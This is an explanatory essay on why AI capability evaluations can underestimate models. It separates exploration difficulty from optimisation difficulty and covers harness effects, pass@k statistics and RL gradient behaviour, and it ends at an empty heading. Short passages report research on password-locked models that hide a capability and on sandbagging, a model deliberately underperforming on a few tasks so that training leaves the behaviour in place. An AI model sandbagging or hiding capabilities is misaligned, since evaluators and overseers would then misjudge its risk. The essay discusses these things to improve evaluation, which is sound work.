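# Exploration difficulty and optimisation difficulty in eliciting the capabilities of AI models

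## What does it mean for a test to underestimate a model?

A capability evaluation is meant to measure how well an AI model can perform a task, as opposed to how it usually behaves. Developers use these evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to train further or release, so a score that is too low can cause real harm. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the evaluator failed to bring out what it can do. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's capabilities by prompting it, giving it tools, sampling many answers, or training it a little further.

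Elicitation can fall short in two ways. Exploration difficulty means the successful behaviour is so rare that nobody finds it. Optimisation difficulty means the behaviour does turn up, but the evaluator's procedure fails to make the model produce it reliably. These problems need different remedies, because a better training method has no successes to train on if every attempt fails, and a longer search won't help if successes are already plentiful and the training is at fault.

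A score can also depend heavily on choices that involve neither search nor training. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known series of puzzle benchmarks, ran it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. (The percentages compare a model's play with a human baseline for how few actions it needs, so 62.7% is not the share of games finished.)

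The two headline runs used different harnesses, the software that sits between a model and a test. Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to save room. The runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when effort is the same. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning effort set to none, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%.

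The second harness could have revealed ability the model already had, or added to it. OpenAI had already argued for the first explanation in July, about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning kept, so on this account the official harness removed something the model normally has.

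OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model, although the article grants that any developer can call the same features. ARC Prize treats one score as a comparison of models through an identical minimal interface and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the memory features its provider built for it. "Revealed" seems the better word here because the adapter supplied memory and no solutions, but only if a model's access to its own earlier reasoning counts as part of the model.

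### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

Arguments of this kind need a definition of when a model is able to do something. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) knew of no rigorous definition and offered an informal one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.

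Their example is translating single words from French into English. A prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because the model could then score well by looking the words up, and the result would be evidence of that ability instead. Many prompts fall between these two, such as those with a list of false friends or twenty worked examples, and the definition gives no rule for them. The definition also has to be stretched somewhat to cover Astra, since it concerns prompts and the adapter is a way of handling memory, though the adapter did not contain a dictionary.

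Under this definition, one good prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts can show that it doesn't, because the next prompt might work. If a working prompt exists and the evaluator doesn't know it, Greenblatt and colleagues call the capability *hidden* from that evaluator. A capability can be hidden without anyone intending it. They cite earlier work in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who happened to describe themselves this way in prompts would have recorded a lower score and had no reason to suspect that it was too low.

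Other groups want capability tests to measure something different. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, aims in its elicitation guidelines (2024) to measure what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", because somebody may steal the model or its developer may publish it, and the new owner can then train it further. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation by its purpose, which is to set an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, rather than by what capabilities the model has.

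These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same result. Suppose no prompt can get a model to write working malware, but it would learn to after an afternoon of further training. A score of zero is accurate by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possession but a serious underestimate by METR's standard. So a claim that a test underestimates a model is incomplete unless it specifies which prompts, tools and training count.

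### The vocabulary, on one small task

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can write a short function that takes a list of meetings, each with a start and an end time, and merges the ones that overlap. To count as correct, the function has to pass ten automatic checks.

The model could write any of a vast number of programs in response to that request, some far more likely than others. The *policy* is the model viewed as this probability distribution over outputs. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, which here is one whole program. In a longer task, a rollout would also include every command the model ran along the way. The *success probability*, *p*, is the chance that a single rollout succeeds. A *reward* is the number the evaluator assigns to a rollout, here 1 if all ten checks pass and 0 otherwise.

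Two kinds of training matter for elicitation. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the evaluator obtains correct merging functions, perhaps from a human programmer or a stronger model, and trains the model to imitate them, so the result depends on the quality of those functions. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own functions without demonstrations, the checks score them, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The result therefore depends on what the model already produces at least occasionally.

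### Two difficulties

Suppose a model has picked up the habit of writing half of a requested function and leaving a comment inviting the user to finish the rest. (METR lists this behaviour as "laziness".) Once in 10,000 rollouts, it writes the whole function correctly. An evaluator who draws 100 rollouts has about a 1% chance of seeing a success. The evaluator will almost certainly record a score of 0 out of 100, and RL on those rollouts will have no success to reinforce.

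This is exploration difficulty, which means that successful behaviour is too rare under the search procedure for the evaluator to find it within the budget. How rare it is depends on the model, the prompt, the sampling method and the number of attempts, and the evaluator can change all of these except the model. For example, adding a sentence to the request that tells the model to write the complete function might raise *p* from one in 10,000 to one in two.

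Suppose instead that 5 in 100 rollouts pass, so the evaluator has working examples to train the model on. After training, the pass rate might rise only to 6 in 100. The model might also learn to merge the meetings in the training examples but fail on new ones, or its pass rate might climb to 60 in 100 and then fall back. These are all cases of optimisation difficulty, in which the evaluator has found successful behaviour but the training procedure fails to make the model produce it reliably.

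Optimisation difficulty can also arise when selecting among a model's answers without any training. If five answers in 100 are right but the selection method can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, the model will keep submitting wrong answers.

### Other reasons for a low score

At least three other causes can leave the same low number on the page.

**The ability is absent.** Under ordinary sampling, a language model gives every possible next token some probability, so even a model that knows nothing about programming has some chance of producing any correct merging function. "Absent" therefore has to mean roughly that no reasonable prompt gets the model to succeed more often than it would by chance, not that *p* is exactly zero. The difference between an absent ability and exploration difficulty is a matter of degree, and counting failures isn't enough to tell them apart.

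**The test is faulty.** The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems drawn from real bug reports. The model has to change a program's code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve.

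The flaws were mostly of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the problem description, so valid solutions crashed before they could be checked. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that wasn't in the problem description. One problem's tests checked fixes for three bugs when its description covered only one of them.

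The flawed problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If the remaining problems were sound, a model with no inside knowledge would have stalled near 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The apparent plateau in ability was therefore at least partly due to flaws in the test.

A fault like this is hard to distinguish from exploration difficulty by looking at the scores alone. If the checks for the merging task import a function named `merge_meetings` but the request never gives that name, the model can write a correct function on nearly every attempt and still almost never pass. More rollouts won't help much, and RL would amount to a search for the name. To find the fault, the evaluator has to compare the failed answers with the checks, which is roughly what OpenAI's engineers did.

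The audit also found an error that inflated scores. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. A benchmark can therefore underrate a model on some problems and overrate it on others, and its overall percentage combines both errors.

**The tools or budget are inadequate.** The budget is what the model may use within one attempt, such as tokens, time and memory. METR gives the example of an agent that reasons very carefully, checks each step, and runs out of tokens before it finishes. Drawing more attempts under the same limit may only produce more unfinished ones.

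Astra's two scores belong mainly here, because ARC Prize used the same model in both conditions and changed how much of its own past thinking the model could access. But the categories are less separate than a list suggests. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Some style of note-taking might have brought Astra close to 99% under that harness too, though two scores aren't enough to tell. If it would have, part of the gap was exploration difficulty, and the rare behaviour was keeping good notes.

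### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction comes partly from reinforcement-learning research, where agents often start out knowing almost nothing and have to find rewards by trial. *Exploration* means gathering new and informative experience, and *exploitation* means using the experience already gathered. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) explains the difference with a person learning to build houses, who may never find a good design, or may find several and be unable to build any of them again. Berseth argues that the usual comparison, between an agent and the best possible agent, doesn't separate these two failures. In his experiments, the failure to repeat good results was often the larger of the two.

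Earlier work had already separated optimisation from exploration. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) identifies the geometry of the optimisation problem as one obstacle, and separately notes that a procedure that samples too little variety may settle on a poor policy. The troubleshooting chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists optimisation, exploration and the evaluation protocol as separate things to check when a project fails.

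Exploration and optimisation can also be separated in practice. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) does this for video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, which are known for rarely rewarding the player. The first phase searches for high-scoring sequences of play without training a policy. When it ends, successful sequences have been found, but no policy can yet produce them. The second phase trains a policy on those sequences.

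The analogy with language models has limits. A language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text before the test, so its first rollouts are nothing like the random actions of a new game-playing agent. An evaluator also usually cares whether a skill was there before training, while a researcher training an agent doesn't. If a model merges meetings correctly after 500 demonstrations, the training may have uncovered the skill or taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this problem about earlier fine-tuning studies. Partly for this reason, they built models with a capability locked behind a password, so that they knew beforehand which capability there was to recover.

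Work on elicitation, the other source of this distinction, draws it without using the same names. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that RL "might fail to explore good behaviors", and separately that SFT might not generalise or might need more demonstrations than anyone has. They distinguish both problems from gains that come from tools, surrounding software, or training runs large enough to teach the model something new. Redwood Research likewise describes spaces of strategies that may be too large to search and, separately, the risks that a model may learn too little from each example or that training may fail to converge.

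Evaluation reports don't seem to have adopted the terms "exploration difficulty" and "optimisation difficulty". A search for the exact phrases found no report that uses both, but it did not cover system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model. The closest thing to a standard vocabulary may be in METR's guidelines, which sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. "Spurious" failures, such as bugs and refusals, have an easy fix that works on nearly every task, "real" failures have no obvious fix, and "tradeoffs" have an easy fix that may do harm on other tasks. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories are natural.

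That scheme does not separate exploration difficulty from optimisation difficulty. METR counts the half-written function as a spurious failure whether the model completes the job once in ten attempts or once in 10,000, because a little training or a better prompt should fix it in either case. But the success rate matters to someone who plans to fix it using RL with a budget of 100 rollouts, since the model will have about ten successes to learn from at the first rate and almost certainly none at the second.

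## When is a behaviour hard to find?

Exploration difficulty is relative to a search procedure and a budget, so a natural measure of it is the chance that a given search succeeds within its budget. Zhang, Tang and Yao (2016), in *Success Probability of Exploration*, define a very similar quantity for reinforcement-learning agents, the probability that an exploration strategy with given settings reaches a desired result on a given task by a given time step. They wanted it to help people whose agents are doing badly decide whether to run them longer, adjust their settings or represent the problem differently. An evaluator who sees a score of zero faces much the same decision.

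### From *p* to a number of attempts

If one rollout succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent rollouts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the model completes the meeting-merging function once in 10,000 rollouts on average, 10,000 rollouts give only a 63% chance of seeing a success. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 rollouts, because the probability that all *n* rollouts fail, 0.9999ⁿ, has to fall to 0.05. When the success rate *p* is small, the number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3/*p*. If *p* were one in ten, 29 rollouts would be enough.

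The formula assumes that every rollout is an independent draw with the same *p*. Separate samples from one prompt meet that condition, but an evaluator can unknowingly break it by setting the temperature to zero. The model then always picks its most likely next token, so 30,000 rollouts from the same prompt are in principle identical.

Long tasks can make *p* tiny even when the model often gets each individual step right. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row and the model makes each one correctly 30% of the time. The whole sequence succeeds with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so an evaluator would need around 500,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

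Small improvements compound in the same way. If the model could notice a wrong choice and try once more, it would get each step right 51% of the time and the whole task right about 0.12% of the time, which is 200 times as often as without the retry. This calculation simplifies real tasks, which usually have more than one route to a solution, and a model that gets the first choice right may well be more likely to get the next one right.

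### Estimating from samples

Evaluators rarely know *p* and have to estimate it. Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* rollouts succeeds. The obvious method is to measure the share of rollouts that succeed and put it into the formula above. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced pass@k in its current form, shows that this gives answers that are too low on average. Its replacement is to draw *n* rollouts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* successes, and compute

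pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* rollouts that contain nothing but failures.

*CodeGen* (2022), a paper on an open model for writing programs, used 200 rollouts per problem and values of *k* up to 100. If 2 of the 200 rollouts succeed, pass@1 is 1%. A random group of 100 misses both successes only if both are among the 100 rollouts left out. The chance of that is 100/200 × 99/199, or about 25%, so pass@100 is about 75%. Calculating it from pass@1 as 1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 would have given about 63%.

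The estimator is unbiased, so it is right on average, but an estimate based on only two successes is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for *p* here is roughly 0.1% to 3.6%, which corresponds to a pass@100 between 11% and 97%.

A benchmark average doesn't show whether more sampling would help. An average pass@1 of 1% could mean that the model solves one problem in a hundred every time and never solves the rest, in which case pass@100 is also 1% and more sampling doesn't help. It could also mean that every problem has a *p* of 1%, in which case taking 100 samples per problem raises the score from 1% to 63%.

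It also matters what is counted as an attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises treating the test cases of a single submission as separate attempts. A merging function that passes eight of its ten checks is one failed rollout, and the eight passed checks do not enter the formula.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k on tasks with short answers, which are much easier to guess than programs or proofs. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks at random has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 94%. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing still gives a pass@1000 of 63%. A high pass@k on such tasks may only reflect a large *k*, which can also mislead researchers who use pass@k to compare models before and after RL. Evaluators can compare the result with the rate expected from random guessing, or check the working as well as the answer.

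When none of *n* rollouts succeeds, the evaluator can still put an upper limit on *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 0 successes in 100 rollouts, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3%. The true value could still be one in 50, one in 10,000, or zero.

Medical researchers commonly use this rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. An evaluator can similarly ask whether the checks would have detected a success. If the checks reject correct answers, as many of the SWE-bench Verified tests did, the 3% limit applies only to the rate of passing the checks, and the model's real success rate may be far higher.

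### What the evaluator is searching through

An evaluator can search for a behaviour by drawing more outputs from one prompt, trying different prompts, varying the model's actions within a long task, or changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The same behaviour may be common in one of these search spaces and almost absent from another.

In the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built, for example, adding the password changes only a few characters of the prompt and makes the capability appear. Without the password, good answers may almost never appear, however many outputs the evaluator samples.

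A behaviour is hard to find when only a small share of the prompts that somebody would actually try elicit it, even if the change needed is small. A password of eight random lower-case letters is a short addition to a prompt, but there are about 209 billion possibilities, and if a near miss does nothing, the evaluator can't tell which guesses are close. "Write the complete function" is a longer addition, but most evaluators would try it within minutes.

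A long task is also easier to search if the evaluator can work step by step. In the earlier example of ten choices at 30% each, an evaluator who could recognise a correct choice and restart from it would need 3.3 tries per step on average, or about 33 for the whole task. Sampling complete rollouts until one succeeds would take about 170,000 rollouts. The saving depends on being able to tell whether an intermediate step is right, which a test that only checks the final result doesn't show.

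*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tests random search over a language model's weights, which seem like the worst space for it because there are billions of them. Gan and Isola added a little random noise to every weight of a trained model and measured whether the altered copy did better on a task. Their "solution density" is the probability that such a copy beats the original by at least a chosen margin, so it resembles *p* with an altered model in place of a rollout.

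Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this density rose steadily with size. Gan and Isola compare finding a specialist near a small model to finding a needle in a haystack, and describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, each better at some tasks and worse at others. They then generated up to 5,000 altered copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard training methods, including RL, but it did not improve a very small model (GPT-2) or models without prior training.

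Some of the gains were only in formatting. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Gan and Isola traced 19.0 percentage points of one model's accuracy to problems that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from problems the original model had got wrong.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then got similar ones without changing the weights. They gave each voter a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, this raised the accuracy of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the weights raised it to 74.7%. Across 28 pairings of models and tasks, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22, and each did better on three of the other six.

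Ordinary sampling with a majority vote scored 92.1% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, about the same as the 91.7% scored by adding noise to the weights. The model already solved 66.6% of those puzzles on a single attempt. Voting over ordinary samples can't select a correct answer that appears once in 10,000 rollouts, because the wrong answers outnumber it.

Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the original weights, and choosing good voters still mattered on weaker models. But these experiments mostly used tasks where success was not especially rare to begin with. Gan and Isola leave open how far their method can reach beyond a model's existing abilities, and its gains levelled off as they made more copies. Neither paper provides much evidence that random changes to the weights would uncover a behaviour with a *p* of one in a million.

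### What the starting model must already make likely

RL also changes the weights, but it uses rewards to decide which way to move them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how far that can make up for a small *p*. In their setting, an algorithm can sample responses from a model and ask for the reward of any response it has sampled. They compare the starting policy, π_ref, with π\*, the best policy available once training has to pay a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The coverage coefficient is

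C_cov = the largest value of π\*(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) over all prompts *x* and responses *y*

Suppose a task has a single good response, which π\* gives 90% of the time and π_ref gives once in 10,000 tries. The coefficient is then 9,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before a highly rewarded one appears by chance, so a low coefficient means good coverage.

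The main negative result is that, in the worst case, every algorithm in this setting has to draw on the order of C_cov samples. This bound is capped at a value that depends on the penalty, and it doesn't apply to an algorithm that queries the rewards of a large share of all possible responses. The proof uses a task with one prompt and one hidden response that earns a high reward. An algorithm can sample the starting model until that response comes up, which takes about C_cov draws, or it can guess new parameter settings that would make the response likely, which takes a number of guesses that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

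Poor coverage doesn't have to increase both the number of responses sampled and the number graded. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many responses but, in its opening phase, requests rewards only for those that differ enough from the ones already graded. The number of rewards it needs stays moderate however many responses it draws. This would matter a great deal to an evaluator who pays experts to grade answers, but the model still has to produce the rare response at some point.

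They also show that, under an extra assumption about π\*, exploring token by token can replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of individual tokens. This could help a lot. In the ten-choice task, making the full sequence certain would require raising its probability about 170,000-fold, but no single choice would need more than a 3.3-fold increase.

The proofs cover a simplified kind of model, roughly one in which training adjusts only the last layer. They also describe a worst case in which nothing points towards the hidden response, whereas a real task may offer partial credit or easier versions to learn from. The algorithms get responses only by sampling the model, so the theorem doesn't apply to an evaluator who can supply a correct demonstration.

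### A search at $300 an attempt

Evaluators can run thirty thousand rollouts of a short function, but for harder tasks the budget may cover only one or two attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the benchmark. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so it gets no credit for guessing "true" or "false".

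Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. The other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once:

| Conjecture | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
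|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The rise from two to five depended on longer attempts as well as more of them. Luck clearly played a part for conjectures 548 and 571, but every solution to the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so repeating the official attempt might not have found any of them.

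Conjecture 1 is a particularly clear example, since Astra disproved it during the official run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices and let failed attempts run to about $550. The disproof cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it. Whether the same rollout counts as a success therefore depends on whether the limit is $300 or $405.

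Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, two to five per conjecture, and all of them failed. This is weak evidence about any one conjecture. The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, but by exact calculation, five failures are compatible with any *p* up to about 45%. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. At $300 each, 30,000 attempts at a single conjecture would cost $9 million.

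Some of the failures may have little to do with finding the right idea. A model could have a correct argument and still run out of money while writing it up in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to a different Erdős problem. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

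The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. So a dozen of the conjectures that Astra failed to solve in these runs were solvable by somebody's search, though not necessarily by Astra's.

### The exploration–exploitation trade-off

Exploration difficulty differs from the exploration–exploitation trade-off, a much older topic in reinforcement learning. The trade-off arises when an agent has to choose between an option that has worked well so far and one it knows less about. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested language models on a standard version of it. The model repeatedly chose one of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the other four did so 40% of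 the time. The model had to find the best button while collecting as many rewards as it could.

In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 settled on worse buttons and never returned to the best one. It explored well when the prompt included a hint to explore, each button's average payout and an instruction to reason step by step. No other combination of model and prompt in the study worked as well. The models date from 2023, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones.

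The best button was not hard to find in the sense used here, because a random press hits it one time in five. The difficulty was deciding how many presses to use comparing it with the others. An evaluator searching for a rare success can face the reverse situation. If a failed rollout uses only its share of the budget, the evaluator gives up no reward by continuing to look, but the success may still be too rare to find.

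The two problems can occur in a single rollout. In a game like those in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules, a model that settles on a theory too early will usually lose. The evaluator, who sees only wins and losses, will record a low *p*.

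## When is an objective hard to optimise once good behaviour has been found?

Optimisation difficulty is the difficulty that remains after exploration has put successful rollouts in the data. One cause appears even in a model with one parameter.

### One number and two outcomes

Suppose a model can give only two outputs, a correct merging function (reward 1) and a broken one (reward 0). A number called a logit, written θ, sets the chance of the correct one:

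*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The expected reward is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is just *p*. Its slope, meaning how fast it rises as θ increases, is

d*p*/dθ = e^(−θ) / (1 + e^(−θ))² = *p*(1 − *p*)

RL is meant to follow this slope, or gradient, uphill. As *Prompt replay* (2026) points out, the signal peaks at a 50% pass rate, where the slope is 0.25. At 99% it is 0.0099, and at 99.9% about 0.001, because a success that was nearly certain anyway leaves little to reinforce.

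Gradient ascent raises θ at a rate equal to the slope. Starting from θ = 0, where *p* is 50%, the time needed to reach a given θ is

*t* = 2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ)

A success rate of 99% corresponds to θ ≈ 4.6 and takes about 108 units of time to reach, where one unit might be ten updates with a learning rate of 0.1. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 905 more units, and going from there to 99.99% takes about 9,000 more. The model succeeded half the time at the start and every update used the exact slope, so these times don't depend on luck or on finding good behaviour.

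*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same pattern holds with more than two options. Even with true gradients, the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* and no faster, so cutting it tenfold takes about ten times as long. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that no constant step size makes convergence faster than this, but a suitable adaptive one does.

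Switching to supervised fine-tuning wouldn't help much when *p* is close to 1. Its slope in the two-outcome model is 1 − *p*, which is then almost the same as RL's slope of *p*(1 − *p*), and the two stretches would take about 103 and 902 units. The methods differ much more when *p* is tiny, because RL's slope is then close to zero while supervised fine-tuning's is close to one.

The same factor appears in real language models, which have billions of weights. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, show that the gradient for any single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the "gradient gap", the difference between the average direction that makes successful responses more likely and the average direction that makes failures more likely. A large gap can partly offset a small *p*(1 − *p*), and training on one prompt can improve another, so the figures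 of 108 and 905 illustrate the pattern but don't predict how long a real run will take.

### When every rollout earns about the same

A pass-or-fail reward is a special case of a more general result. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any bounded reward,

size of the gradient ≤ 6 × *L* × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

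where *L* is the output length and γ measures how strongly the weights affect the model's logits. The standard deviation is taken over the model's own outputs to one prompt. If nearly everything the model is likely to write earns the same reward, the gradient vanishes, whether that reward is good, bad or middling. For example, an evaluator might reward merging functions by the share of checks they pass. If every likely program passes eight out of ten, they all earn 0.8 and RL has almost nothing to go on, although a perfect program would earn 1.

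To rule out poor exploration as the explanation, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly from the reward for every one. They trained small models to spread their probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among the earlier ones. On those examples, RL couldn't reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while SFT reached one quickly.

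This is a nearly pure case of optimisation difficulty, because the training procedure took the right answer into account at every step and the models still learned slowly. But the models gave that answer very little probability, so an evaluator who could only draw samples would have run into exploration difficulty first.

The evidence from ordinary text tasks is less clean, and it comes from GPT-2 and T5, which are now very old models. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when SFT came first. Raising the learning rate made RL worse. A higher rate applies to every prompt, so those with vanishing gradients still contribute almost nothing.

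*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to reward models, which score another model's answers. Even if a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, training can still be slow when all the likely answers get nearly equal scores. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model that spread its scores more widely sometimes produced faster improvement.

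The problem is more extreme in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular RL method for language models. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the rollouts succeed, none is better than average, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates the chance that a group is all correct or all wrong. With eight rollouts and a 99% success rate, that chance is about 92%.

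GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which partly offsets the flat slope. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the average update then scales with √(*p*(1 − *p*)) in large groups and is weaker in small ones. In the two-outcome model, going from 99% to 99.9% would take only about twice as long as going from 50% to 99%, instead of eight times.

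Small training sets make saturation worse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 prompts that showed no learning. Training returned to each prompt about 80 times, and the paper attributes the failure to prompts dropping out of the update as their groups saturated, until the few that remained dominated it. GRPO did learn with 1,000 prompts. Another remedy, which the paper credits to Yu and colleagues, is to replace all-correct and all-wrong groups with groups from new prompts.

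### Why the last percent matters

Stopping at 99% is usually fine for a short task, but an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 200-step task only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). With the 905 extra units of training needed to reach 99.9% per step, it would complete about 82% of such tasks.

This assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them is fatal. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it finishes about 37% of the time. Still, a model can score much lower on a long task than it would if its steps were slightly more reliable, and the evaluator may mistake the low score for a missing ability.

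Rare failures are also hard to detect during training. Redwood Research argues that if a model sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability) on only a few of the many tasks in a training set, the effect on the average loss, the error that training reduces, may be so small that training leaves the behaviour in place. Suppose one example in 1,000 triggers the failure and has three times the usual loss. Removing the failure would lower the average loss by only 0.2%. An unintentional failure that appears once in 1,000 tasks could survive training for the same reason.

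How much this matters depends on what the test is for. A slip on one task in 1,000 hardly changes a benchmark average, but Redwood Research is concerned with risk assessments that depend on whether the model does something dangerous on *any* of a large number of tasks.

### Credit and blame in a long rollout

Rewarding the whole task instead of each step can give a stronger signal. A model that completes a 200-step task 13% of the time produces plenty of successes and failures to compare. If a single logit controlled all 200 steps, the slope of the whole-task success rate would be about 0.27, compared with 0.0099 for a reward on each step separately.

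The drawback is that the reward no longer shows which steps mattered. *RISE* (2026) describes this as a credit-assignment bottleneck. GRPO and similar methods give every token in a response the same credit, so the update can't separate helpful reasoning from irrelevant or harmful reasoning. In the 200-step example, a failed rollout contains a little over two mistakes on average, and training discourages the other 198 or so steps just as strongly.

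With enough rollouts, an evaluator can identify mistakes because they occur more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones. But this can take many rollouts when each one has hundreds of steps, and an evaluator with a fixed budget may exhaust it before the pattern is clear.

### Noise in the gradient

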